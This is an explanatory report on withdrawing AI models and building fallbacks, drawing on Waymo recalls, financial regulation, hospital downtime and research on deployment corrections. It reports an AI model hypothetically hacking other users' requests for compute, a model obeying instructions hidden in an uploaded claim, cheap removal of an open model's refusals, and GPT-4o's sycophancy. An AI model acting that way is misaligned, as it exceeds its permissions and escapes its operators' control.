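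In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs into freeway construction zones six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. All 3,871 affected cars had new software by June 29, according to Waymo's filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026). Some had begun to return to freeways on June 25. Freeway service in the Bay Area had still not resumed on July 30, when *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported that it would resume within days.

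The new software did not solve the problem. Between October 1 and November 9, Waymo cars were involved in 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Nobody was hurt and the cars hit nothing. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from the state's freeways starting November 11. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a spokesperson said the latest incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

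California's order applied only within the state, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, rides on city streets continued as normal. Waymo then filed two recalls on the same day, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The table lists them with two earlier recalls.

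| Recall | Fault | Remedy | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Cars that had stopped for a school bus set off again too early | Software update | NHTSA is investigating whether it failed |
| June 2026 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | Software update | Cars entered closed lanes again from October |
| November 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | None yet | Cars stay off freeways |
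| November 2026 | Cars did not respond properly to police directing traffic by hand | Software update | Waymo finished it on November 6, before filing |

During the first recall for construction zones, eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* warned that keeping cars off freeways could make rides longer. That delay is minor compared with having no service, and the restriction gives Waymo time to work on a better remedy. The DMV has set no date for lifting its ban and first wants proof that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

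A partial withdrawal needs a boundary the operator can enforce. Freeways are easy to mark on a map, but a school bus can be on almost any city street, so Waymo could not have avoided them by keeping its cars off a few roads. It relied on a software update instead. Most of the violations NHTSA is now examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed that update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

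The boundary can also be temporary. Driverless cars must leave an area and stay out when officials close it to them during a public safety incident, under rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

### Withdrawing an assistant from some of its work

An office can set its own limits on an AI assistant. It might stop the assistant from paying claims but let it continue drafting letters, or bar it from handling one type of claim.

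Suppose the claims office finds that its model misjudges hail damage, and that hail accounts for one claim in five. Staff can close 440 claims a day with the model and 250 without it. If they handle only the hail claims by hand, the number they can close each day is

1 / ((1 − s)/c + s/f) = 1 / (0.8/440 + 0.2/250) ≈ 382,

where s is the share of claims kept from the model, and c and f are the daily rates with and without it. (The formula assumes that hail claims take as long as any other.) With 400 claims arriving, the backlog grows by 18 a day. After ten working days the office has about 180 unfinished claims, which it can clear in four and a half days once the model is fixed, compared with 37.5 days after a complete withdrawal.

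This works only if the office can recognize a hail claim before the model reads it. If the model does the sorting, it will miss some hail claims by putting them under another heading. Subjects are harder to exclude than roads, which is why Anthropic's filter on Fable 5 also catches harmless programming requests.

### How far the comparison holds

Every Takata inflator of a given type had the same design fault, but how dangerous each one was depended largely on its age and the climate, so regulators could rank vehicles by risk and repair the worst first. With a hosted model, every request may go to an identical copy, and the danger depends on what the user asks it to do. For example, a car insurer in a city where it never hails could safely keep using a model that misjudges hail.

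Waymo's cars resemble AI models in that every copy can have the same defect but fail only in certain situations. The June recall form lists the defect in 100% of the cars, but describes only 13 occasions on which a car drove into a construction zone. Waymo could not have found the dangerous cars by age or serial number. It had to identify the situations that the software handled badly, and its first two attempts missed some of them. An operator that can't yet identify those situations has a stronger case for stopping the whole product.

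Devices also take much longer to withdraw than hosted models. Anthropic cut off every Fable 5 user within hours. In the Takata recall, carmakers had to find owners and persuade them to visit a dealer, and by March 2016 their completion rates ranged from 0.04% to 39.5%, according to the Senate Commerce Committee staff. Waymo owns all its cars, so it had no owners to trace and took the cars off freeways within a day of the May incidents. Finding a remedy and installing it on every car still took six weeks.

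Central control can also stop users from continuing with a recalled product, an option that mattered a great deal to Philips's patients. A recalled ventilator kept running at home, so the patient and doctor could decide that using it was safer than stopping. Customers cannot make that decision when a provider switches off a hosted model. The provider could make an exception for a few customers, as Anthropic eventually did with Mythos 5, but to do that on the first day it would have to know in advance which customers would suffer most. Philips started asking patients for that kind of information only after they had waited for months.

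## Fallback capacity in banks, hospitals and technology firms

Banks, hospitals and technology firms have relied on computers for essential work for decades, so they try to plan for the loss of a system. Most of their methods are older than AI assistants but still apply when an assistant fails or is withdrawn.

### The longest interruption a bank can bear

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Operational resilience* requires banks and insurers to list the customer-facing services whose loss could endanger the firm, its policyholders or, for some firms, the country's financial stability. For each service they must set an impact tolerance, the most disruption the service can bear. The tolerance always includes a length of time and may include another measure, such as the number of interrupted transactions.

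A firm setting a tolerance must assume the disruption has happened, whatever its cause or likelihood. An insurer can decide how long customers can wait for payment without knowing whether a server fault or a government order will stop its model. The cause matters later, when the firm tests itself against "severe but plausible" scenarios, because a two-hour outage and a permanent withdrawal need different fallbacks.

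The rules took effect on March 31, 2022, and firms had until March 31, 2025, to ensure they could stay within their tolerances. A firm remains responsible even if a supplier causes the failure. A service must produce reliable results as well as keep running, so an insurer can't meet the standard by switching to a model that assesses claims on time but inaccurately. The Prudential Regulation Authority accepts that suspending a service sometimes does less harm than continuing it. It also wants firms to test some scenarios in which they expect to exceed their tolerance, so that managers learn where the limits are.

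The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) also requires firms to plan for leaving a supplier. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 17, 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *DORA*. The act (European Union, 2022) requires an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function, in case the supplier fails or its service gets worse. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business or harming its clients, and must test its plan for moving the work to another supplier or back in-house.

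The compliance company Copla argues that a termination clause and a notice period don't satisfy DORA's exit-planning duty, though many firms believe they do, because a firm can have the right to end a contract and still be unable to work without the service. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* summarizes this argument. The Pentagon had a similar problem in 2026, when it could order Claude's removal in a day but took seven months to finish moving the work.

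An insurer needs one plan for outages and another for replacing a model permanently. A six-month exit plan doesn't help during an outage, and being able to operate for four hours without a model doesn't show that the insurer can replace it permanently.

### What financial regulators said about AI in 2026

Regulators wrote both sets of rules before banks used AI assistants widely. In 2026 they mostly extended their attention to AI rather than writing detailed new rules for when an assistant fails or is withdrawn.

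On July 13, British regulators began to oversee four "critical third parties", technology suppliers whose failure could affect many financial firms at once. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names them as units of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Banks must still plan for a supplier's failure themselves, and the Treasury can add other suppliers. EU supervisors had published a similar list of 19 companies in November 2025. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* describes them as a mix of cloud, data center, telecommunications and financial technology companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were on neither list.

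A bank that buys Claude through Amazon therefore has a supervised company between itself and Anthropic. This may make technical failures less likely, but it would not have kept Fable 5 running in June.

Research from the European Central Bank (ECB) in November found that reliance on a few AI providers could expose financial firms to shared risks even if they used the technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). For example, one bank's credit scoring and another's fraud detection could stop at the same time.

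The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, proposed 12 "sound practices" for AI in June. A&O Shearman's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) reports that the last two cover technology and suppliers. A response to the consultation warned that people's skills can erode while the AI does the work, which weakens exit plans that fall back on manual service.

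Supervisors have also been pressing banks in private. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the Bank of England and the ECB want better recovery plans, and that three US regulators are asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The article relies on anonymous sources, and much of the concern is about cyberattacks rather than the loss of a model.

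American banks have less written guidance. According to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off Bank AI*, guidance that federal agencies issued on April 17 leaves out the kinds of AI most relevant here. The article argues that a bank must decide before an incident who may shut off a model, since a faulty model can repeat a mistake across thousands of decisions before anyone notices. A claims office has to decide this too, and the person it chooses also needs to know how the work will get done afterward.

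### When the EU can order a withdrawal

If a national authority finds that an AI system in any industry breaks the EU AI Act and endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it can require the company responsible to correct the system, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be no later than 15 working days.

The Act uses "withdrawal" and "recall" more narrowly than most people do. Withdrawal prevents further supply of a system, while a recall retrieves or disables a system that organizations already have. A recall therefore disrupts existing customers more, although it is hard to enforce once people have downloaded a model's weights.

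These national powers have applied since August 2, 2026. On the same day, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act against providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that doesn't comply.

The Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as scoring people for credit, were originally due to take effect that day too. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Under these rules, an organization that has reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous must suspend its use without waiting for an order. A bank that suspended its credit-scoring system would need another way to decide on loans that same day. Handling routine car insurance claims is not on the list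 of high-risk uses, so the imaginary claims office would probably not have this duty.

Fifteen working days is much longer than the few hours that Fable 5's customers had. It is enough time to move to a second model that the office has already tested, but probably not to choose a new model, rewrite the prompts and retrain the staff.

### Hospitals on paper

Hospitals regularly lose access to their electronic health records for a time because of maintenance or a fault. Staff call this downtime. The US government's SAFER guides, a set of safety checklists for health records, recommend keeping enough paper forms on each unit for at least eight hours of care and holding regular drills.

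During a typical downtime, nurses open a read-only copy of recent records on a few designated computers with emergency power. Doctors write orders on paper, and new patients get temporary identification numbers from a list prepared in advance. People deliver test results by hand or by telephone. When the system returns, staff enter the information from the forms and check that each page belongs to the right patient.

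Hospitals often have to use their plans for working without electronic records. Sittig, Gonzalez and Singh surveyed large US health systems for a 2014 paper, *Contingency planning for electronic health record-based care continuity*. Of those that answered, 96% had had an unplanned downtime in the previous three years, and 70% had had one longer than eight hours. Three institutions reported patient injuries caused by downtime.

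The evidence on how well paper fallbacks work is less encouraging. In *Implications of electronic health record downtime* (2018), Larsen, Fong and colleagues searched 80,381 safety reports and found 76 that described a problem during downtime. In 35 of the 76, staff had not followed the downtime procedure or had none. In 21, a problem occurred even though staff had carried out the procedure successfully. About half of the 76 reports involved laboratory orders and results, and many involved mistaken patient identities.

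These figures can't show how often paper procedures fail, because nobody files a safety report about a downtime that goes well. They do suggest that staff can't always follow the procedures they have. They also show that paper is weakest at passing information between departments. A later study by some of the same researchers found that laboratory results took 62% longer on average during downtime.

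Long outages do more harm. A 2023 working paper by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay on ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a hospital's computers, found that the number of patients treated fell by about a fifth in the first week and that patients already in the hospital when an attack began became more likely to die. These attacks usually disable much more than the health record system, so the findings don't measure the effect of losing a single program.

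A hospital that loses only an AI note-taking tool is much better off, because its doctors can type their own notes and still open the records. The read-only copy is still worth imitating, for example by keeping an up-to-date list of claims that staff can open without the AI.

### Google's deliberate outages

Google runs a service called Chubby that helps programs on many computers agree on which of them is in charge, so that two don't change the same data at once. Its worldwide version failed so rarely that other Google teams built services that could not work without it. When it did fail, those services failed too, and many of Google's users noticed.

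Google's engineers responded by deliberately taking Chubby offline in any quarter when real faults had not used up the downtime its availability target allowed. Teams that had come to depend on it found out soon after, while the dependence was still fairly easy to remove. Google's *Service Level Objectives* explains that users build on the performance they actually get, whatever level the service has promised.

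The outages can be short. If the target were 99.99%, the permitted downtime in a 90-day quarter would be about 13 minutes. That would be enough to reveal a program that crashes without Chubby, with little harm to most users. Google doesn't report how many hidden dependencies the outages exposed.

An AI provider with thousands of customers is unlikely to plan outages for them, but a customer can simulate one by blocking its own access. A planned outage of 13 minutes would reveal software that can't fail over, but not that staff have forgotten how to assess a damaged car, because they could wait for the model to come back.

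### What three days without AI can cost

Consider an office more dependent on AI than the claims office in the earlier examples. It receives 2,000 claims each working day and can handle 2,200 with AI but only 800 without. If it loses the AI for three days, the backlog is

3 × (2,000 − 800) = 3,600 claims.

Once the AI returns, the office has spare capacity for 200 claims a day, so clearing the backlog of 3,600 takes 18 working days. Losing the AI for another three days in that time would add 3,600 more claims.

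The delay to any one customer is much shorter. If the office handles claims in the order they arrive, the longest wait is about 1.8 working days. The claim that waits longest arrives 1.2 days into the loss. By then the staff have handled 960 of the 2,400 claims received, and the remaining 1,440 take them another 1.8 days at 800 a day. An insurer with an impact tolerance of two days' delay would just stay within it. If the insurer also had to avoid falling below half of normal volume for a day, it would fail, because 800 is only 40% of 2,000.

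The order in which the office handles claims also matters, because it determines which customers wait longer. If 300 of the daily claims are urgent and the office can handle 800 a day, it can finish every urgent claim on the day it arrives by taking those first.

Even a little overtime after the AI returns can clear the backlog much faster. Raising capacity from 2,200 to 2,400 claims a day doubles the spare capacity and cuts the clearing time from 18 days to 9.

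### Choosing a fallback

After the overlapping outages of September 3, 2026, Tauschek recommended deciding in advance which work can wait in a queue, which can go to a smaller model and which must go to people. Work can also go to another AI provider or to ordinary software, such as fixed rules that sort claims by postcode and amount. The table compares how these options usually perform.

| Fallback | Speed of switching | Quality | Cost | Faults it may share with the main model |
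|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider | Seconds to hours if tested; weeks if not | Often close to the original | Testing and a live contract | Cloud company, network, government orders, sudden surges in demand |
| Smaller model on the office's own machines | Minutes if it is already running | Lower on difficult work | Computers that are often idle, and staff to maintain them | The office's own power and network; similar errors |
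| Ordinary software | Minutes | Reliable on simple cases, useless on unusual ones | Keeping the rules up to date | The office's own databases |
| Queueing | Immediate | Unchanged, but late | Little at first, then overtime and late payments | None, if the queue is stored separately |
| People | Immediately if they are present and in practice; months if the office must hire | Good on unusual cases, uneven in a hurry | Salaries and practice | Few |

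In a hypothetical example, the larger office chooses among three fallbacks. A second provider would need half a day to take over and would then let staff handle 2,100 claims a day. A local model would allow 1,500 a day and ordinary software 1,100, both with no delay in switching.

| Fallback during a three-day loss | Backlog when the AI returns | Working days to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Second provider | 350 | 1.75 |
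| Smaller local model | 1,500 | 7.5 |
| Ordinary software and staff | 2,700 | 13.5 |
| Staff alone | 3,600 | 18 |
| Queueing everything | 6,000 | 30 |

The second provider is by far the best option while it is working, but if it fails too, the office is back to 18 days. A mixed plan is therefore more sensible than buying only the best option. The office could send most claims to the second provider, keep a local model or simple rules for routine claims in case that provider fails, and have people practice handling the urgent ones.

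The office could not afford to rely on people for everything. Handling 2,000 claims a day without the assistant would take two and a half times its present staff, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day. Queueing claims costs almost nothing and works well for an outage of an hour. The office receives 250 claims in an hour of its eight-hour day, and handling them later takes just over a day of spare capacity, even if staff process none during the outage.

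### Retesting a second model

In this example, the second provider's speed depends on work done beforehand. Tauschek advises testing a backup with real prompts, structured outputs, tool calls and safety rules, and checking its speed, its cost and where the provider stores data.

Prompts need retesting on a new model because they contain corrections for the old model's errors. For example, staff may have added "do not guess the date of the accident" after the old model invented a few dates. The new model may apply this too literally and leave the date blank when a driver has written "last Tuesday", so a person has to fill it in.

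A tool connection can fail without an error message. A model uses a tool by writing a request in a set format, for example to look up a policy or pay a driver, and other software carries it out. One model may write April 3 as 03/04 and another as 04/03. Both are valid dates, so the software may accept either and look up coverage for the wrong day.

A second provider's safety settings may be too strict or too weak. Its filter may block a claim that describes a violent injury, which the first provider's filter allowed, or its model may be more likely to follow instructions hidden in an uploaded document, such as one to approve the claim. An office should test for both problems, using genuine injury claims and deliberately deceptive ones. It should also set firm limits, such as the largest payment an agent may make, in the payment software, so that they apply whichever model is running.

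The backup account also needs testing, because providers limit how many requests a customer can send. An account that has handled 20 test claims a month may not accept 2,000 a day. Tauschek recommends keeping login credentials, capacity and contracts active for this reason. Sending a small share of everyday claims to the second provider would keep them active and also show when one of that provider's updates had changed the results.

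### A day without the main model

Removing the main model for a day shows whether the fallbacks work together. If the larger office removed it for everyone and staff worked by hand, the resulting backlog of 1,200 claims would take six working days to clear. British regulators warn firms that a test should not carry a material risk of causing a disruption. The office could instead run the test with a tenth of its staff and claims. Even if that team worked by hand all day, it would leave only 120 claims unfinished, which the whole office could clear the next day.

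Managers first choose who can end the drill and under what conditions, such as an urgent claim waiting more than two hours. They don't tell the team which morning it will be. At 9 a.m., an engineer cuts the team's connection to the model, because removing the model from a menu would not stop programs that call it automatically. The drill will be too easy unless outside vendors also take part, since their tools may still reach the same model through the vendors' accounts.

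In the morning, the claims should move to the second provider. The office records how long it took someone to notice the loss, how long the switch took, and what happened to claims an agent had half finished. At noon the engineer cuts off the second provider too, because more than one provider failed at the same time on September 3. The team then works with ordinary software and by hand until the end of the day.

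Afterward, an experienced handler checks a sample of the morning's and afternoon's decisions without knowing how the team made them. The office also tests the return to the main model, which can go wrong if both models process the same claim. Tauschek's list of things to measure includes output quality, cost, recovery of the queue and the time taken to switch in each direction.

A drill on a quiet Wednesday may make the office look better prepared than it is. The British rules apply tolerances at peak times as well as ordinary ones, so the office should eventually repeat the drill in a busy week, perhaps after a storm. A one-day drill also can't test a withdrawal lasting months. For that, managers can work through a written scenario in which the model never returns, and find out how long it would take to sign a contract, adapt the prompts and hire people.

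### Keeping people or hiring them back

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank apologized, said it had been wrong to treat the jobs as redundant, and let the employees keep them.

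The bank's figure of 2,000 calls a week was a weak basis for cutting 45 jobs. It works out to about nine calls a day for each job, and a full-time call center employee would normally answer more than that.

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna reported that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely on flexible schedules so that customers could always reach a human. The AI assistant continued to handle most chats.

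Both cases show that managers can misjudge how much human work remains after a company introduces an AI assistant. They don't show how a company copes when the assistant stops, because the AI was still running in both. The Australian bank could correct its mistake within weeks because it still had the employees, while Klarna had to find and train new ones.

Hiring takes too long to help when the model is unavailable for three days, though it may help after a permanent withdrawal. Former claims handlers who now do other jobs in the company are a better reserve because they could return the same morning, if they still have access to the software and have practiced recently. Flexible workers like Klarna's could serve the same purpose if the company gives them enough ordinary work to stay in practice.

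### What the surveys asked

The largest relevant survey of 2026 comes from ISACA, a professional association for people in IT audit, security and related work. Of the respondents, 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system because of a security incident (ISACA, *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 2026). Another 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes (ISACA, *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape*, 2026). Only 12% said their organization had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly (ISACA, *The AI Security Gap*, 2026).

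Some of the other 88% may have had a tested process, since 39% of respondents in the same survey did not know whether their organization had a documented process at all. An auditor, for example, may be unaware of a procedure that the security team practices every month, which is still a problem if the auditor discovers the fault. Among the 681 European respondents, 59% did not know how quickly their organization could stop an AI system, and 21% said it could do so within half an hour, according to SecurityBrief UK's *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (2026).

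Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, asked 230 US banking professionals what their institutions were least prepared for. About 34% chose procedures for shutting down a model, and about 38% chose reporting an AI failure to regulators (Wolters Kluwer, 2026). Together these make up the 72% in Crosman's (2026) headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, which is more alarming than the survey question supports. A bank can have a working kill switch and still consider it the weakest part of its preparations, and the 38% who chose reporting did not say that they had no way to stop a model.

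Grant Thornton's *Banking insights 2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), based on responses from 950 business executives, found that banks were more likely than any other industry surveyed to describe their AI controls as untested. Banks may test less, or years of supervision may have made them stricter about what counts as a test.

The questions in all of these surveys are about controlling or stopping AI. An office that can halt its model in a minute may still have no other way to process 2,000 claims. None of the published results give the share of organizations that have tried to do their work without AI.

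## Whether dependence makes an AI system harder to switch off

An organization with no other way to do its work may keep running a model that it suspects is dangerous. David Collingridge described the underlying dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

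In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) apply similar reasoning to AI developers. They expect developers to find it harder to restrict a model as more people use it and its uses become more sensitive, because customers, shareholders and possibly regulators will want it to keep running. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model for science, after three days because it made things up. Other companies had not had time to build much on either model. O'Brien and colleagues worry that developers will be less willing to withdraw models that many products rely on, but had no case involving such a model to compare with Tay and Galactica.

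*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that people could eventually suffer an effectively irreversible loss of influence over the economy and the state, even if every AI system did what its users asked. In its account, companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people's work, spending and taxes. As AI takes over more of the work, firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that don't. Firms also stop training people for tasks they expect to automate, which makes automating those tasks more necessary. The paper calls this "anticipatory disinvestment".

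That argument is about influence over society, and switching off one product is a much smaller problem. But anticipatory disinvestment directly affects fallbacks. When one insurer loses its model, its customers can go to another insurer, but no insurer will have spare capacity if they have all stopped training claims handlers and a fault affects all their models.

So far this is mostly a forecast, since AI is still used in only a small share of US work hours. When Commonwealth Bank of Australia moved too early to cut customer service jobs, it could still reverse the decision within weeks. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled, firms would have more time to notice which skills they were losing.

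### The probability at which stopping pays

A simple decision rule separates the parts of the argument. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let p be the probability that a model will cause serious harm if it keeps running, H the size of that harm, and C the cost of stopping, including lost work and the price of a replacement. Stopping is worthwhile when

p × H > C, or p > C/H.

If the harm would cost $500 million and switching the model off would cost $40 million, switching it off is worthwhile only when the chance of harm exceeds 8%. An organization that puts the chance at 5% would keep the model running. A fallback that cuts the cost of switching off to $8 million lowers the threshold to 1.6%, which would give the same organization good reason to stop the model.

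So far, dependence has appeared only as a higher C, but deeper integration can also raise H. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how integrating AI deeply into society can create systemic weakness, in which small disruptions accumulate until one event triggers a catastrophe. Dependence raises the threshold only if C grows faster than H. The table shows how this could work for a group of insurers.

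| Situation | C | H | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $40 million | $500 million | 8% |
| The model does twice as much of the same work | $80 million | $1 billion | 8% |
| The staff also forget how to do that work | $160 million | $1 billion | 16% |
| The staff keep their skills, but the model pays claims without review | $80 million | $2 billion | 4% |

The third row probably overstates the effect of deskilling on the threshold, because staff who can no longer assess a damaged car are also less likely to notice the model's mistakes, which raises p or H. A lower threshold also doesn't make stopping less costly. In the last row, the insurers should stop at half the original probability, but stopping costs them twice as much.

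The rule also assumes that p is known, but Collingridge argued that people learn about the harm only through use. OpenAI discovered how sycophantic its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was after releasing it to everyone. An organization may therefore learn that p is high only after C has risen.

A developer can usually restrict a model without shutting it down. O'Brien and colleagues list measures such as blocking certain users, limiting the number of requests, removing features and prohibiting high-stakes uses. The developer can also cut off most customers while keeping the model available to a few whose work is critical to safety.

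Suppose a partial restriction would cost $5 million and prevent 80% of the expected harm in the first example. The restriction is worthwhile if p is above 1.25%. A full shutdown after that would cost another $35 million and remove the remaining $100 million of possible harm, which is worthwhile only if p is above 35%. A good partial restriction therefore lets a developer act much earlier and makes a full shutdown necessary less often.

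O'Brien and colleagues recommend that contracts with customers who could suffer serious harm from a shutdown include an agreed fallback. They add that in some areas, such as decisions about launching nuclear weapons, relying on a fallback could be riskier than limiting the use of AI in the first place.

### Who pays, and what stopping achieves

The person who decides whether to stop a model may not bear the full cost of stopping it or of the harm it could cause. A developer that withdraws a model can lose revenue and customers to a less careful rival. If the model stays in use and causes harm, much of the damage may fall on people who have never dealt with the developer. Suppose that in the first example the developer would bear half the cost of stopping, or $20 million, and a tenth of the harm, or $50 million. Considering only its own losses, it would stop the model only if the probability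 of harm exceeded 40%. Between 8% and 40%, it would keep the model running even though stopping would reduce the total expected loss.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest ways to narrow this gap. Developers could exempt safety withdrawals from the uptime guarantees in their contracts, so that they feel less pressure to bring a dangerous model back. They could also pool their losses through a mutual insurance club, as shipowners do.

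Decision-makers can also be biased toward switching a model off. The US officials who ordered the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 experienced almost none of the harm it caused customers. Someone so little affected may stop a model whose danger is too small to justify it. Whether that happened in June depends on how dangerous Fable 5 was, which Anthropic and the administration still dispute.

The rule also holds only if stopping a model removes the whole risk. If it removes only a share r, the threshold rises to C/(rH). Users can lower r by delaying or evading the withdrawal, as some Pentagon staff did by creating new workflows with Claude, and as some Italians probably did with VPNs in 2023. If half the risk remains, the threshold in the first example doubles to 16%. But people may respond differently to the withdrawal of a dangerous model, since most people in these two groups probably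 saw no danger in the one they were using.

A replacement with the same fault also lowers r. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that hacks into other users' requests to get more computing power for its own task. The developer shuts it down and refuses to bring back earlier models until it has checked whether they could do the same. A rival's model may be no safer, because some dangerous capabilities could appear in most models above a certain size. Carmakers faced a similar problem with Takata's airbag inflators. A second provider can therefore make stopping less disruptive without making it more effective.

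An organization may also need AI to investigate or repair the damage. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI decisions in government could become too complex for people to review without using yet more AI. The imaginary claims office could also need AI for review, simply because of the number of claims. If its model had misjudged claims for 60 working days, the staff would have 24,000 to recheck. At 250 a day, they would need 96 working days and could handle no new claims during that time. If another model picked out the 1,200 most suspicious claims, the staff could check those in five days, though they would miss some errors.

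Dependence on AI makes it harder to give up AI altogether, but it is a weaker reason to keep a particular faulty model. An office that needs AI for a review can use a different model, and the provider can keep the faulty one running only for investigators. The closest real example is the suspension of Mythos 5, which security teams used to find software flaws. There is no public record of an attack that succeeded because of the suspension.

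### Reasons to expect that withdrawal will remain possible

Central hosting makes a shutdown technically quick. Anthropic removed Fable 5 less than five hours after receiving the government's letter. O'Brien and colleagues point out that cloud companies could also shut systems down, since most large-scale AI runs in their data centers. But a quick shutdown does not reduce C, and may increase it by leaving customers no time to prepare.

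Developers also don't always control every copy of a model. Anthropic could not access the copies of Claude that its partners had installed for the Pentagon. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers require partners who hold a model's weights to comply with any decision to withdraw it. Such a requirement would have made Claude easier to stop, but would have given Anthropic the kind of power over military operations that the Pentagon feared.

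Dependence can also encourage organizations to pay for fallbacks. If an organization has a 5% chance each year of having to stop using its AI system, cutting the cost of stopping, C, from $40 million to $8 million saves it an average of $1.6 million a year. An organization with a tenth as much at stake would save only $160,000 a year, which might not cover the cost of the fallback. British and EU rules also push banks and insurers to pay for fallbacks.

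The Pentagon's experience suggests that this investment can come too late, since its officials did not draw the lesson about relying on one model until after the dispute. Kulveit and colleagues would expect firms to let human skills decline anyway. Both predictions could come true if firms buy access to a second model, which is fairly cheap, and stop training people, who are expensive. Such firms could cope with an outage at one provider but not with a fault common to both models.

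Organizations have withdrawn heavily used models, which is the best evidence that dependence doesn't rule out withdrawal. The Pentagon replaced Claude during a war. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after protests in 2025 but removed it from ChatGPT in 2026. However, neither organization was responding to an urgent danger when it made the final withdrawal. Users had time to move in both cases, and most of ChatGPT's users had already left GPT-4o.

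The withdrawals that took hours mostly involved new products, such as ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 and Fable 5. No provider or government appears to have suddenly shut down, for every customer, a hosted model that organizations had relied on for years. These cases therefore can't show whether dependence would stop anyone from switching off such a model in an emergency.

### Models that nobody can recall

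A firm that runs its own copy of an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) can keep working if the developer has an outage, goes bankrupt or withdraws the model from sale.

The same independence prevents a recall, because a developer can remove the files from its website but can't delete the copies other people have made. O'Brien and colleagues accept that most of their proposed restrictions are unenforceable for downloadable models. Cloud companies could still shut down large deployments on their own machines, but a firm running a copy in its own building would have to agree to stop.

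In September 2026, an American developer reported on the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites an assessment which found that an estimated $4,400 of work cut the model's refusal rate from about 95% to 3–6%. The US government could have Mythos 5 switched off in an evening, but nobody can do that to Zhipu's model because its weights are public.

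Downloading a model protects a firm's access to that version but not to later ones. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging Chinese policy under which developers would release basic models freely, submit the most advanced ones to a security review and keep the most sensitive ones inside China. A foreign firm might then have a model that worked as well as ever while its competitors moved to better ones. That would be much less disruptive than a sudden shutdown and would leave the firm time to plan a switch to another model.

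### The House report on Chinese models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They argue, much as Collingridge did, that a cheap foreign technology spreads because it works, and that by the time the government recognizes the danger, removing it "takes years and costs American taxpayers billions of dollars". Congress had to fund a $5 billion program to replace network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE.

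Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports this as a warning that removing Chinese AI models would also take years and cost billions. The chairs believe the same pattern is emerging in AI, but the years and billions come from their account of earlier technologies. In their foreword, they say replacing AI models would take months of work.

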